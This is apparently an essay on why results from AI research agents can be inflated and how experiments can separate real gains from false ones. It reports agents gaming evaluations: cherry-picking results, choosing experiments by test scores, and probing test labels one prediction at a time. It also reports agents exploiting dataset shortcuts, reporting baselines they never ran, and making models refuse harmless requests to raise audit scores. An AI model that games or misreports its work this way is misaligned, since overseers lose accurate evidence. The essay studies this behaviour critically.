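Suppose an agent introduces a new loss function, a longer warm-up and a larger batch size at once, and accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. The agent credits the loss function in its report. When each change is tested alone, accuracy is 80.1% with the new loss function, 80.0% with the longer warm-up and 81.9% with the larger batch size, so the batch size accounts for nearly all of the gain.

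*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) tested the surviving edits of two programs that automatically redesign agents. For MapGPT, a navigation agent, a single edit to how the agent describes what it sees accounted for most or all of each program's gain. One program's full set of edits raised the success rate by 5.6 percentage points, and its description edit alone raised it by 5.7. The other program's full set raised it by 6.6 points, of which a similar edit accounted for 5.2. The remaining edits for MapGPT changed the success rate by between −3.6 and +0.3 points. In another navigation agent, an edit that had survived the search lowered the success rate by 7.0 points. The programs' own records of which edits had helped did not show any of this.

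That study added each edit to the baseline by itself. The other common form of ablation removes each change from the finished recipe, and the two can give different results. If two changes fix the same problem, each may add 2 points alone while both together also add 2. Removing either one then doesn't lower the score, so both look useless. If two changes work only in combination, adding either one alone shows no gain. Running both forms of ablation is therefore safest. For the 20 changes in Karpathy's run, this means training 42 recipes, including the original and the final one, whereas testing every combination would take more than a million. Each recipe also needs enough seeds to detect the effect of a single change, which is probably much smaller than the total gain.

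Many papers instead add components one after another in a fixed order. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for research agents, includes a draft table in which accuracy rises from 61.2% to 66.2% with module A, to 67.2% with A and B, and to 67.7% with all three modules, A, B and C. The draft's intended conclusion is that A provides the largest gain. But the table has no run with B or C alone, so either might have added 5 points if it had come first.

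Ablation is routine work that agents can do. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces a published model of how cells respond to genetic changes or drugs, then removes or alters the model's components. On three such models, it identified the components that mattered most with 93.3% accuracy. But agents don't necessarily work this way unless told to. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists changing several factors at once as a common failure of the agents studied, which left them unable to tell whether they were improving.

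### Reporting only the best results

An agent can also run fair comparisons and then report only the favorable ones. For example, a method that makes no difference might be tested on ten benchmarks where noise gives the measured gains a standard deviation of 1 point. Its average gain on all ten will be close to zero, but its average gain on the best four will be about 0.9 points.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (September 2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could know it from its training data. They designed a separate experiment for each of four faults.

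To test benchmark choice, they gave the systems 20 data sets of varying difficulty, under random names and in random order, and asked them to pick four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of its selections, whatever their difficulty. Easy data sets made up 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices when it could see the best existing scores, which were higher on easier data, and 18.0% when the scores were hidden.

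To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a model that hadn't trained on those labels could not reliably exceed 80% or 70% accuracy. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 trained on the test labels. But in 5 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used its own synthetic data or a subset of the real data, and reported accuracies of up to 100%. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. Agent Laboratory's papers did not disclose this, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't either.

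To test for metric misuse, the researchers gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 two equally reasonable versions of accuracy and added label errors that lowered one more than the other. Neither system consistently chose the version with the higher score. When the task description listed one particular metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, even when its score was lower. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both but sometimes substituted a metric of its own.

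Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both clearly failed the test for post-hoc selection. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five finished experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Agent Laboratory chose that experiment in 78.5% of trials before the swap and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the rate fell from 82.0% to 31.5%. In 49.0% of trials after the swap, it chose the experiment with the worst validation results and the best test score, an experiment it had never chosen before the swap. A system that saves the test set for final evaluation would not see test scores when choosing, although a careful researcher who saw them might also distrust a model with excellent validation results and a terrible test score.

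These faults are hard to find in a finished paper. When a language model checked projects for a particular fault, it was right 51.4% of the time from the paper alone, about as good as guessing, and 74.0% when it also had the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%, although the researchers had planted many of those examples. Even with all the records, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

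More recent auditors have done better on blatant cases. In a pilot study for *Automating ML for Science*, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for instance by reporting results on only a favorable part of the test set. Language models from three companies later read the full logs, and each caught all five cases.

### When reviewers can see the experiments

*ResearchGym*, from February 2026, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and gave an agent based on GPT-5 12 hours and $10 of model use per run to beat the remaining baselines. The agent succeeded in 1 of 15 runs, on a task about explaining time-series predictions. In that run it beat the original paper's method on one version of the main metric (0.589 against 0.463) but scored below the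 baseline on another (0.525 against 0.573).

On a task where a model learns new categories over time, the agent's best run reached about 94% of the original paper's performance, averaged over two metrics. But the baseline in the agent's own folder had higher accuracy, 86.8% against the agent's 80.4%. The average over the agent's three runs was only 30.8%. In an image-search task, a different agent, Claude Code, reported about 79% accuracy both for finding images from text and for finding text from images. The two figures came from different configurations, each of which scored 0.1% in the other direction. The researchers discarded the result.

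By October 2026, at least one of four agents had beaten the reproduced baseline on every benchmark in *Automating ML for Science*, and Claude Opus alone had done so on 18 of 20. These results don't directly measure progress since ResearchGym, because the four agents had eight powerful GPUs for 12 hours and worked on different problems, and the result for all 20 benchmarks counts the best agent on each.

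In May 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, presented ResearchArena, in which three agents wrote 117 computer science papers. An automated reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. When other reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. Part of the drop could come from the change of reviewers, so the researchers' own inspection is better evidence:

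| Share of papers with the fault | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings did not match the code and logs | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Too few data sets, models or seeds | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments or baselines missing | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Some of Kimi Code's papers reported scores for baselines that the agent had never run. All three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their papers cited newer ones. Of the three, Codex wrote the papers that most closely matched its records, but it often labeled its work a pilot study and tested little. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

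*Beyond the Text* (September 2026) found at least one mismatch between claims and code in 28 of 96 repositories that agents had produced. The most common mismatch was an implementation that differed substantially from its description. In eight repositories, the code reproduced the reported numbers but did not support the claims made about them. Checking such claims therefore requires reading the code as well as rerunning it.

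Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code for research by AI systems. These records can reveal selective reporting only if they include every run, even crashes and abandoned ideas, and the budget given to each baseline. Readers can then see which benchmarks the agent left out. A dated plan also helps them find ablations that the agent intended to run but never reported. In one of the tests in *Act As a Real Researcher*, agents must find such gaps in 150 experiment logs and decide whether the missing results suggest cherry-picking.

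## Gains that do not carry over to other data or models

A fair comparison on fresh test examples still covers only one kind of data, one model and one training length, and a recipe may work because of something peculiar to that setting. Suppose the negative reviews in a collection of film reviews tend to be longer. A change that helps the model use length will raise its accuracy, and the gain will persist with new seeds and new reviews from the same website, where the same pattern holds. If length has nothing to do with opinion in product reviews, the gain will disappear there. A recipe can also depend on the model. Dropping every training example whose label differs from the model's prediction is useful if the model is usually right, but with a weaker model it would remove good data. Similarly, a batch size that suits a five-minute run might not suit a five-hour one.

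A final test set can't show whether a gain carries over to other data or models, because it comes from the same source as the validation set. The experimenter has to run the recipe on another model or score it on a held-out benchmark, a separate benchmark that the agent never optimizes. Two studies by Anthropic researchers, published in April and August 2026, did both.

### From chat data to math, code and production

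In the April study, Wen and colleagues gave nine agents an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study this by having a weak model supervise a strong one. In this study, the weak model, with half a billion parameters, labeled the training examples and made many mistakes. The strong model, with four billion parameters, trained on those labels. The agents looked for training methods that would make the strong model much better than the weak one.

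The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. With a teacher at 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a student at 75%, the PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0. If the gap between teacher and ceiling is narrow, small errors in measured accuracy cause large errors in PGR.

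The agents searched on a data set of chat answers, where the task is to predict which of two answers is better. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on this data and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

Part of that figure comes from the search itself, because some agents used their unlimited submissions to pick lucky seeds. They also worked out a few test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. The chat result alone therefore can't show how good the methods are.

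Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' ideas on two new tasks, checking math solutions and checking code. They retuned the settings for each task but did not change the methods. The idea with the best chat score worked on both tasks. The other worked on math but failed on code. It relied heavily on what the strong model could predict without training, and the strong model was much worse at judging code than math.

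Wen and colleagues took a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data and applied it to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and another set of chat preferences. The method uses the untrained strong model's preferences between answers, and the strength of those preferences, to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong. It then trains the student on corrected labels and repeats the correction with the student's predictions. The best configuration improved the held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

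Wen and colleagues suspect a problem with their own setup. They had asked the model to answer with a single letter, A or B, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Letting the model reason before it chose might have strengthened them, but the researchers did not try this. The comparison was also uneven, because the agents had spent hundreds of hours fitting their methods to the small models, while the researchers tried only one way of reading the large model's preferences. The trial shows that the method needs a strong model with clear preferences, a condition that the small-model experiments met and the production setup did not, but it leaves open whether the method can work at scale.

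### Shortcuts that passed an out-of-distribution test

Wen and colleagues searched only on chat data because, on the math and code tasks, agents found ways to predict the labels without using either the teacher's labels or the strong model's abilities. In the math data, the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. For the code data, the researchers had collected solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would dominate. Agents grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. They also wrote tests and ran the code.

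The researchers had tried to prevent this, for example by balancing correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that difficulty alone would not predict the label. None of them anticipated the shortcuts the agents found, and when they patched the tasks, the agents found others.

Each task also had an out-of-distribution test, which used data chosen to differ from the training data. The math test used problems from a different competition, and the code test used harder problems. Methods that exploited the shortcuts still scored well on both tests.

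The likely reason is that the same shortcut still worked on the new problems. If a data set contains many attempts at each problem, the most frequent answer can be right whichever competition the problem comes from. If the same language models wrote the easy and the hard solutions, knowing which model wrote a solution helps with both. An out-of-distribution test can expose a shortcut only if it changes the feature that the shortcut depends on. *BAITBENCH* could include such a test because its shortcuts, unlike these, were planted deliberately.

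Picking the most frequent answer is a sensible way to solve math problems when many attempts are available. But the experiment is meant to represent a future in which people supervise AI on work they cannot check, where the most common answer could easily be a mistake that many attempts share. The gain on this benchmark is real, but it does not help with the problem the benchmark represents. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents search on several data sets from different domains and testing the results on new ones.

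### Several benchmarks and a hidden one

The August study, by Chen and colleagues, largely followed that advice. Its agents looked for training methods to correct ten alignment failures in models with two to seven billion parameters. For each failure they optimized three to five benchmarks at once, some of them different parts of one larger benchmark. A separate program computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each:

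gap closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

This resembles the PGR, but its upper end is a perfect score, which may be impossible for any model to reach. The agents maximized the geometric mean of these shares, which is the m-th root of the product of m numbers. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. The score is zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark.

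For each failure, Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden, which had to test the same mechanism as the others on different material. In the case of deception, a model that lies under pressure has a different problem from one that lies when instructed to, so a benchmark for the second would not fairly test a fix for the first. The table gives the best score for each failure, what was new in the hidden benchmark, and the size of a larger model on which the researchers repeated the training.

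| Failure | Gap closed in the search | New in the hidden benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text-adventure games | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | Other incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Agents that use tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Another kind of jailbreak | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes, other occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation | 3.7× |
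| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from the same benchmark | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises, repeated pushback | 2× |

The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to the larger models, four of which came from a different model family. Some hidden tests were much more similar than others to the benchmarks used in the search. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden data were an unused part of a benchmark the agents had optimized for.

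The researchers also audited the models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents situations to provoke a failure and another rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

These results differ in how independent they are of the search. For the hidden-benchmark result, Chen and colleagues used whichever method led the search, so the hidden scores did not affect the choice. For the larger models and the audits, they chose the leading method with the best hidden score. That made the hidden benchmark a validation set, so the larger models' scores on it may be slightly too high. The effect should be small, since the best of three equally good methods looks better than it is by only 0.85 standard errors on average. The audits are the cleanest test in the study because their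 results did not affect the choice of method.

The audit scores also suggest that the last part of the search achieved little. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method on the leaderboard reduced this to 2.5, and the winner to 2.1. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The method at the bottom of the deception leaderboard scored 8.1, worse than no training, even though it had improved every benchmark in the search.

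Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may stop measuring what the audits measure, small models may not be able to get much safer in half an hour of training, or the benefit may still be growing, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. Luck could also contribute, since each winner is the best of more than a hundred.

Another experiment shows that benchmark scores and audit results can be only loosely related. The researchers repeated the search for two failures but allowed only methods that a language model rated as novel. For sycophancy, the best novel method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% for the original winner, but it did worse in the audits and was barely better than no training. For power seeking, both winners closed 41% of the gap, but the novel one was far safer in the audits. Because the researchers ran only one search of each kind,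 chance could explain some of these differences.

### Optimizing one benchmark at a time

Chen and colleagues tested whether the number of benchmarks mattered by letting a team of agents optimize just one of the three prompt-injection benchmarks. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the other two, both drawn from the online game Tensor Trust, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, where the negative figure means it did worse than no training. The full search, which used all three benchmarks, would have given this method a score of zero.

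They conclude that the method was specific to one benchmark. But their results chart shows that it closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, almost as much as on the one it was optimized for, so the hidden benchmark would not have revealed that the method was narrow. Both of these benchmarks place malicious instructions in material that the model is processing, whereas Tensor Trust's players attack the model directly. This difference may be why the method worked on those two benchmarks but not on Tensor Trust.

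A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave clearer evidence that gains can fail to carry over. Each of three teams of eight agents optimized a different benchmark, and the typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three scores the team had not optimized. The average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every team, one score rose and two fell.

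One of the three scores is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, which measures a side effect rather than safety, as Chen and colleagues explain in their chart's caption. An average of the three could therefore be misleading, because a safer model that refuses more requests would gain on two scores and lose on the third. But two scores fell for each team, so at least one of those was a safety score.

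A simple model explains why several benchmarks should help. Suppose a method's gain on any benchmark has a general part, which is the same on every benchmark for that failure, and a specific part, which is different on each. Let their standard deviations across methods be g and b. If the agents average m benchmarks and keep the best method, the expected fraction of its lead that carries over to a new benchmark is

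g² / (g² + b²/m)

When g and b are equal, this is 50% with one benchmark and 80% with four. The formula is the same as for selection among noisy scores, with the specific part in place of noise. Adding benchmarks reduces the specific part, provided that their specific parts are unrelated, while adding seeds or test examples reduces only noise. Two benchmarks that share a format or a way of collecting labels reduce the specific part less than two unrelated ones would.

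Showing an agent additional metrics affects it differently from including them in its score. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an autoresearch system that focused too narrowly on its main metric. Reporting secondary metrics and explaining in the instructions why each one mattered reduced the problem, but the agent still had a single number to optimize and never questioned whether it was the right one.

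### What the capability checks let through

Training can make a model safer by making it worse at other tasks, for example by teaching it to refuse requests. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every method on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 grade-school math problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions about format or content. They rejected a method if its 95% interval on any of the three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

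That rule catches only large losses. A model that is right on 70% of 200 prompts has a 95% interval of about 6.4 points on either side, so the trained model's accuracy has to fall by nearly 13 points before the two intervals separate. Testing the difference directly would detect a drop of about 9 points, and comparing the two models prompt by prompt would usually detect a smaller one. Chen and colleagues put the detection limit of their check at 11 to 13 points and say that it rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

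Instruction-following got worse for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them, and every drop passed. The math score fell by 10.0 points for the reward-hacking method. Chance could explain one such drop, but it is a much less likely explanation for declines in all ten methods, even though some of them share a target model and therefore a baseline score.

Anthropic's summary of the study nevertheless says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but adds that they may have harmed unmeasured abilities. A retitled version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), makes the weaker claim that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

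Agents searching for higher scores tend to go as far as a check allows. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to do better on ten safety measures, this time with the audit itself supplying the score. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 out of 100, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The best accepted submission scored 21.6. Its measured rate of needless refusal was also above the untrained model's, and it passed only because the lower end of its interval just touched the limit. Of 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the check for needless refusals. Without that check, the agents would have reported more than twice the progress by making the model less useful.

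The agents optimized their audit scores in this experiment, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The same applies to the study's trial on a production model, in which Claude Sonnet 5 searched for ways to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best method closed 65% of the gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model, but that 65% is the best result from more than 50 solutions the agent tried on the same audit. The agent also searched directly on the large model, so the trial did not test whether a method found on small models works on a large one, as Wen and colleagues' production trial did.

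### What the difference in design explains

The April study searched on one data set and had mixed results elsewhere, while the August study searched on several benchmarks and improved all ten hidden ones. The number of benchmarks may not explain the difference, because the two studies set very different tests. Each hidden benchmark in the August study measured the same failure as the search, and a method passed if it beat an untrained model. In the April study, the researchers either compared a method with their best tuned baseline on a new subject or checked whether its gain on a production model stood out from the noise. The largest model in the August study's transfer tests had 14 billion parameters. The August study also used a newer agent, Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 4.6.

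The single-benchmark runs are better evidence because they used the same kind of agent and the same checks as the main search. They suggest that methods optimized on several benchmarks carry over better than methods optimized on one, most clearly for jailbreaks. However, the runs cover only two of the ten failures. They also don't show how many benchmarks are enough, because nobody varied the number step by step.

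Another design difference probably mattered. Chen and colleagues' agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, so unlike the agents in April, they couldn't sort the test answers by author or find the most frequent one. They could still fit their training data to the style of a benchmark they knew by name, and a few tried to.

Held-out benchmarks can also test improvements to a research agent itself. Srikanth and colleagues tested the agent that their AIDE² system had rewritten on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. The final version matched or beat the company's hand-engineered agent on all four. Some of its largest gains came on a weather-forecasting benchmark, although none of the selection tasks involved weather or physics simulation. This transfer is more distant than most in the August study, but the weather benchmark was one task with three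 seeds, and the older agents' results on it varied widely from seed to seed.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Agents search on small models because each experiment takes little compute, and most never learn whether the best recipe works on larger models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) names this as a limitation of its own experiments and suggests including transfer in the agent's objective.

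*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searched for ways to select training data for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then used seven of the selections to train a model with 7 billion. The top two recipes swapped places on the larger model, and the third fell to fifth. The differences between recipes also shrank. The recipe that ranked first on the small model led the fourth-ranked one by 5.9 points there, but by only 0.1 on the large model. Results on the small model were thus enough to identify a group of good recipes but not the best one, and the size of a recipe's lead was a poor guide to how much it would help the larger model.

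A search on small models can also reject methods that would work well on large ones. Wen and colleagues found that methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed in their experiments, and they think this was because the models were too limited to benefit. Scores don't reveal such mistakes, because nobody goes on to test the methods that the search has rejected.

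### A metric and 300 human judges

Sometimes the score stands for something that only people can judge. In May 2026, Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, tested how well an agent's metric matched people's preferences. In Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?*, Claude Opus 4.7 ran 50 autoresearch experiments of about ten minutes each, training a small chat model on pairs of answers with one labeled better. The metric was how often the trained model agreed with the labels on new pairs. The untrained model scores 0.500 by construction.

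After eight hours, the loop's best lasting recipe scored 0.492. A researcher then asked the same language model to review the experiments and suggest something the loop had not tried. It proposed training an adapter, a small add-on to the model, and keeping only pairs with a clear winner. About 300 people compared answers from the resulting models without knowing which model had written each one.

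| Recipe | Metric | Preferred over the untrained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Default training | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2 to 61.0) |
| Loop's best | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2 to 60.8) |
| Small adapter, filtered data | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6 to 74.2) |
| Larger adapter, filtered data | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9 to 67.9) |

The metric matched the judges on the big difference between the first two recipes and the last two, but it appears to differ from them on which adapter is better. Prolific's technical report, *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, calls the larger adapter the worse model and traces the problem to the labels, which came from GPT-4. GPT-4 tends to favor long, heavily structured answers, so a model with more capacity to imitate them could score higher and please people less.

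The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a reversal is weak. When people compared the two adapters directly, they chose the larger one 52.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie. The smaller one came first only in a ranking that combined all the comparisons. Prolific also reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the metric and the judges, but with only four recipes, a random order would reach at least that correlation one time in six. The judges saw models that had trained for about an hour on the full data, while the metric scores seem to come from the loop's shorter runs, so training length could explain some of the disagreement.

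The kind of prompt made a bigger difference. People preferred the lower-scoring model's answer in 21 of 72 cases where the prompt asked for personal advice, but in 24 of 40 where the answer needed the right emotional tone. An agent that optimized this metric further might raise the overall score and keep improving the model's advice while making its condolences worse.

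## Designing an experiment that separates real gains from inflated ones

New seeds, a final test set, a tuned baseline and a held-out benchmark each expose a different kind of inflation. Experimenters who need several of them have to plan their order, because some controls can't be added later. Experimenters can't forget test scores they have already seen or recover runs that nobody logged.

### Before the search

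The experimenter starts by writing down the claim, including the data, the model size, the training time and the smallest gain that would matter. Testing the claim that a recipe lowers bits per byte by at least 0.005 on a given corpus after five minutes of training requires new seeds and a final test set. Testing a claim about large models also requires large training runs, and the experimenter has to reserve computing time for them before the search uses it up.

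The plan should also specify how to analyze the results. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no link. Each could choose the sample, the weights and the control variables, and each got the answer it was told to get, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855. The estimates are compatible, although Fa and Culjak call the conclusions conflicting. The second agent chose a less precise analysis, and its 95% interval of −0.0050 to 0.0060 includes the first agent's estimate of −0.0045 in the same units.

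With the claim and the analysis settled, the remaining preparations are:

1. Split the data, by group or by time if rows are related, and put the final test set where the agent cannot reach it.
2. Fix the evaluator and check it on predictions whose correct scores are known.
3. Tune the baseline, then run it with several seeds to measure the noise floor.
4. Calculate from the noise floor how many runs it takes to confirm the smallest gain that matters, and reserve them.
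5. Give the rest of the budget to the search, with a fixed limit.

The search needs a stopping rule. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, stop their search when none of the last six runs has beaten the earlier best by more than the noise floor. The confirmation runs need a stricter rule, with the number of seeds fixed in advance, because testing after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

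A dated plan lets other people check that the experimenter kept to it. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (Zhang, 2026) tested models that predict how tiny fluid channels form droplets. For one set of tests, Zhang fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before downloading the data, stored a hash of the plan, and revealed each table's hidden labels only once.

### During the search

A complete log is more useful if the agent also records what it expects from each run. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), every experiment has a card that records the prediction and the outcome in a fixed format and that nobody can edit afterwards. Jain and Linares also require the agent to state, before each run, a numerical result that would count as failure. A reader can then tell a prediction from an explanation that the agent thought of later.

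Limiting what the agent may change makes gains easier to attribute. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, let each search change only one part of the procedure: the features that describe a molecule, the model, or the training data. Before every run, their system restored all the other files from a clean copy. A search limited this way cannot find improvements that need two kinds of change at once.

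### After the search

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) compares an agent's search to fuzz testing, in which a program feeds software many unusual inputs to find bugs. Coverage, the share of the code the inputs reach, is a good guide for the search, but reaching a line does not prove it contains a bug. Similarly, a validation score can guide an agent without proving that its final recipe is better.

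To test whether a recipe's gain is real, the experimenter freezes the recipe, retrains it and the baseline with new seeds, and scores both once on the final test set. Ning and colleagues froze, retrained and tested the winners of nine searches, covering 36 prediction tasks. The table gives the winners' average improvement over their baseline, first on validation data and then on test data.

| Benchmark suite | Features | Model | Training data |
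|---|---|---|---|
| TDC (22 tasks) | 1.3% → 0.1% | 4.1% → 0.3% | 3.2% → 1.3% |
| MoleculeNet (10 tasks) | 2.0% → 1.0% | 1.8% → 2.3% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Polaris (4 tasks) | 2.8% → −1.4% | 6.6% → 4.2% | 2.2% → −1.9% |

Seven of the nine gains shrank. Ning and colleagues attribute the loss in the TDC model search to choosing the best of 100 trials on small validation sets. They attribute the loss in the Polaris data search to the outside measurements that the agent added, which came from different laboratory tests. This second explanation is less secure, because the feature search on Polaris lost just as much without outside data, and an average over four tasks is noisy.

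If the winner fails on the test set, the experimenter can't just try the runner-up on the same set, because the better of two test scores is again a selected score. Comparing the leading recipes on new seeds before using the test set is safer. Jain and Linares did this for a spacecraft docking problem, where lower scores are better. The recipe with the best single run had scored 0.33 in that run but averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds. They chose a recipe with a wider network, which averaged 0.38 and varied much less.

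The next step is ablation, which means undoing edits to see how much each one matters. Jain and Linares did this on a second problem, in which one spacecraft approaches another. When they undid the agent's nine edits one at a time, five clearly mattered and four seemed to do nothing. But undoing those four together raised the average error from 0.101 to 0.192 meters, so they conclude that the four matter only in combination.

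However, their test may have been too coarse. It treated any effect smaller than 0.13 meters, half the baseline's seed noise, as nil. That threshold is larger than the final recipe's entire error, and even the joint effect of 0.091 meters would fall below it. Ablations should instead judge effects against the final recipe's own noise, which was only 0.007 meters.

Removing a useless change creates a new recipe, which needs its own confirmation. Tests on new data and larger models come last because they use more resources and are worth running only on a recipe that has passed the earlier tests.

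### A holdout for an agent's forecasting methods

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adds a final test to Karpathy's loop. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth into one. A simple average is hard to beat. Shin had earlier co-developed a method that drops some forecasters and pulls the others' weights toward equality, but it lacked a rule for choosing its two settings in real time. The agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, had to find one.

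The agent could edit only one script. A fixed evaluator scored each version on 65 quarters, from late 2000 to the end of 2016, and the agent had to log each result before deciding whether to keep the change. Three independent searches ran 661 experiments in total. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, so the agent could not have found that data in its folder. The table shows the typical forecast error divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 means the forecast was more accurate than the simple average.

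| Method | Search period | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (232 experiments) | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 (228 experiments) | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 (201 experiments) | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |

Run 2 halved the error in the search period but cut it by only 19% afterwards. Run 3 looked better than Run 1 in the search period, then did worse than the simple average. With only 36 new quarters, none of the differences from the simple average is statistically significant (the p-values for an improvement are 0.18, 0.13 and 0.85), and Shin warns that the tests have little power. When Shin rebuilt the data set from current GDP figures, Run 3's ratio for 2017–2025 changed from 1.089 to 0.962, while the other two barely changed. The evidence that Run 3's method is harmful is therefore weak,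 but its 19% gain in the search period clearly did not last.

Shin also scored simpler versions of each method. Most of Run 2's advantage came from a correction that subtracts 80% of the latest forecast error. Without it, the ratio for 2017–2025 was 0.990. The correction can use the latest error because the evaluator supplies every outcome up to the previous quarter. Someone forecasting several quarters ahead would not yet know that error. The holdout follows the same timing, so it cannot test forecasts made that far ahead.

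The log shows that the agent drifted from its task. Its instructions prohibited combining Shin's method with others, but also encouraged "more radical approaches" when progress stalled. Run 2 ended up ranking forecasters by their past errors. Run 3 stayed closest to the assigned method and did worst on the new data. An early version from Run 1 that only tuned that method had a ratio of 1.027. The holdout results therefore give some support to the claim that agents found better ways to combine forecasts, but they provide no evidence that the agents solved the tuning problem.

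Shin points out that an agent can know about holdout data from training even when the data isn't in its folder. Opus 4.6, for example, may have been trained on information about the euro area's economy after 2016.

### Running the loop where there is nothing to find

A negative control is an experiment in which the effect cannot exist, so any gain the loop reports is false. One way to build one is to shuffle the labels, which breaks their connection with the data. Another is to use a task made of random numbers, as *BAITBENCH* does with its coin-flip labels.

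A placebo version works for scores such as bits per byte, which have no separate labels to shuffle. The evaluator ignores the agent's change and returns the score of the unchanged baseline trained with a new seed, so the final "gain" is due only to chance. The random-score loop in *research loops and self-improvement* works in much the same way.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) stress in *Phantom Evidence* that the control must go through the whole procedure, including selecting the best result. In their illustrative numbers, a single analysis looks convincing 2% of the time when there is nothing to find. If someone runs 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the rate rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. A control that repeats only the final analysis would still show 2%.

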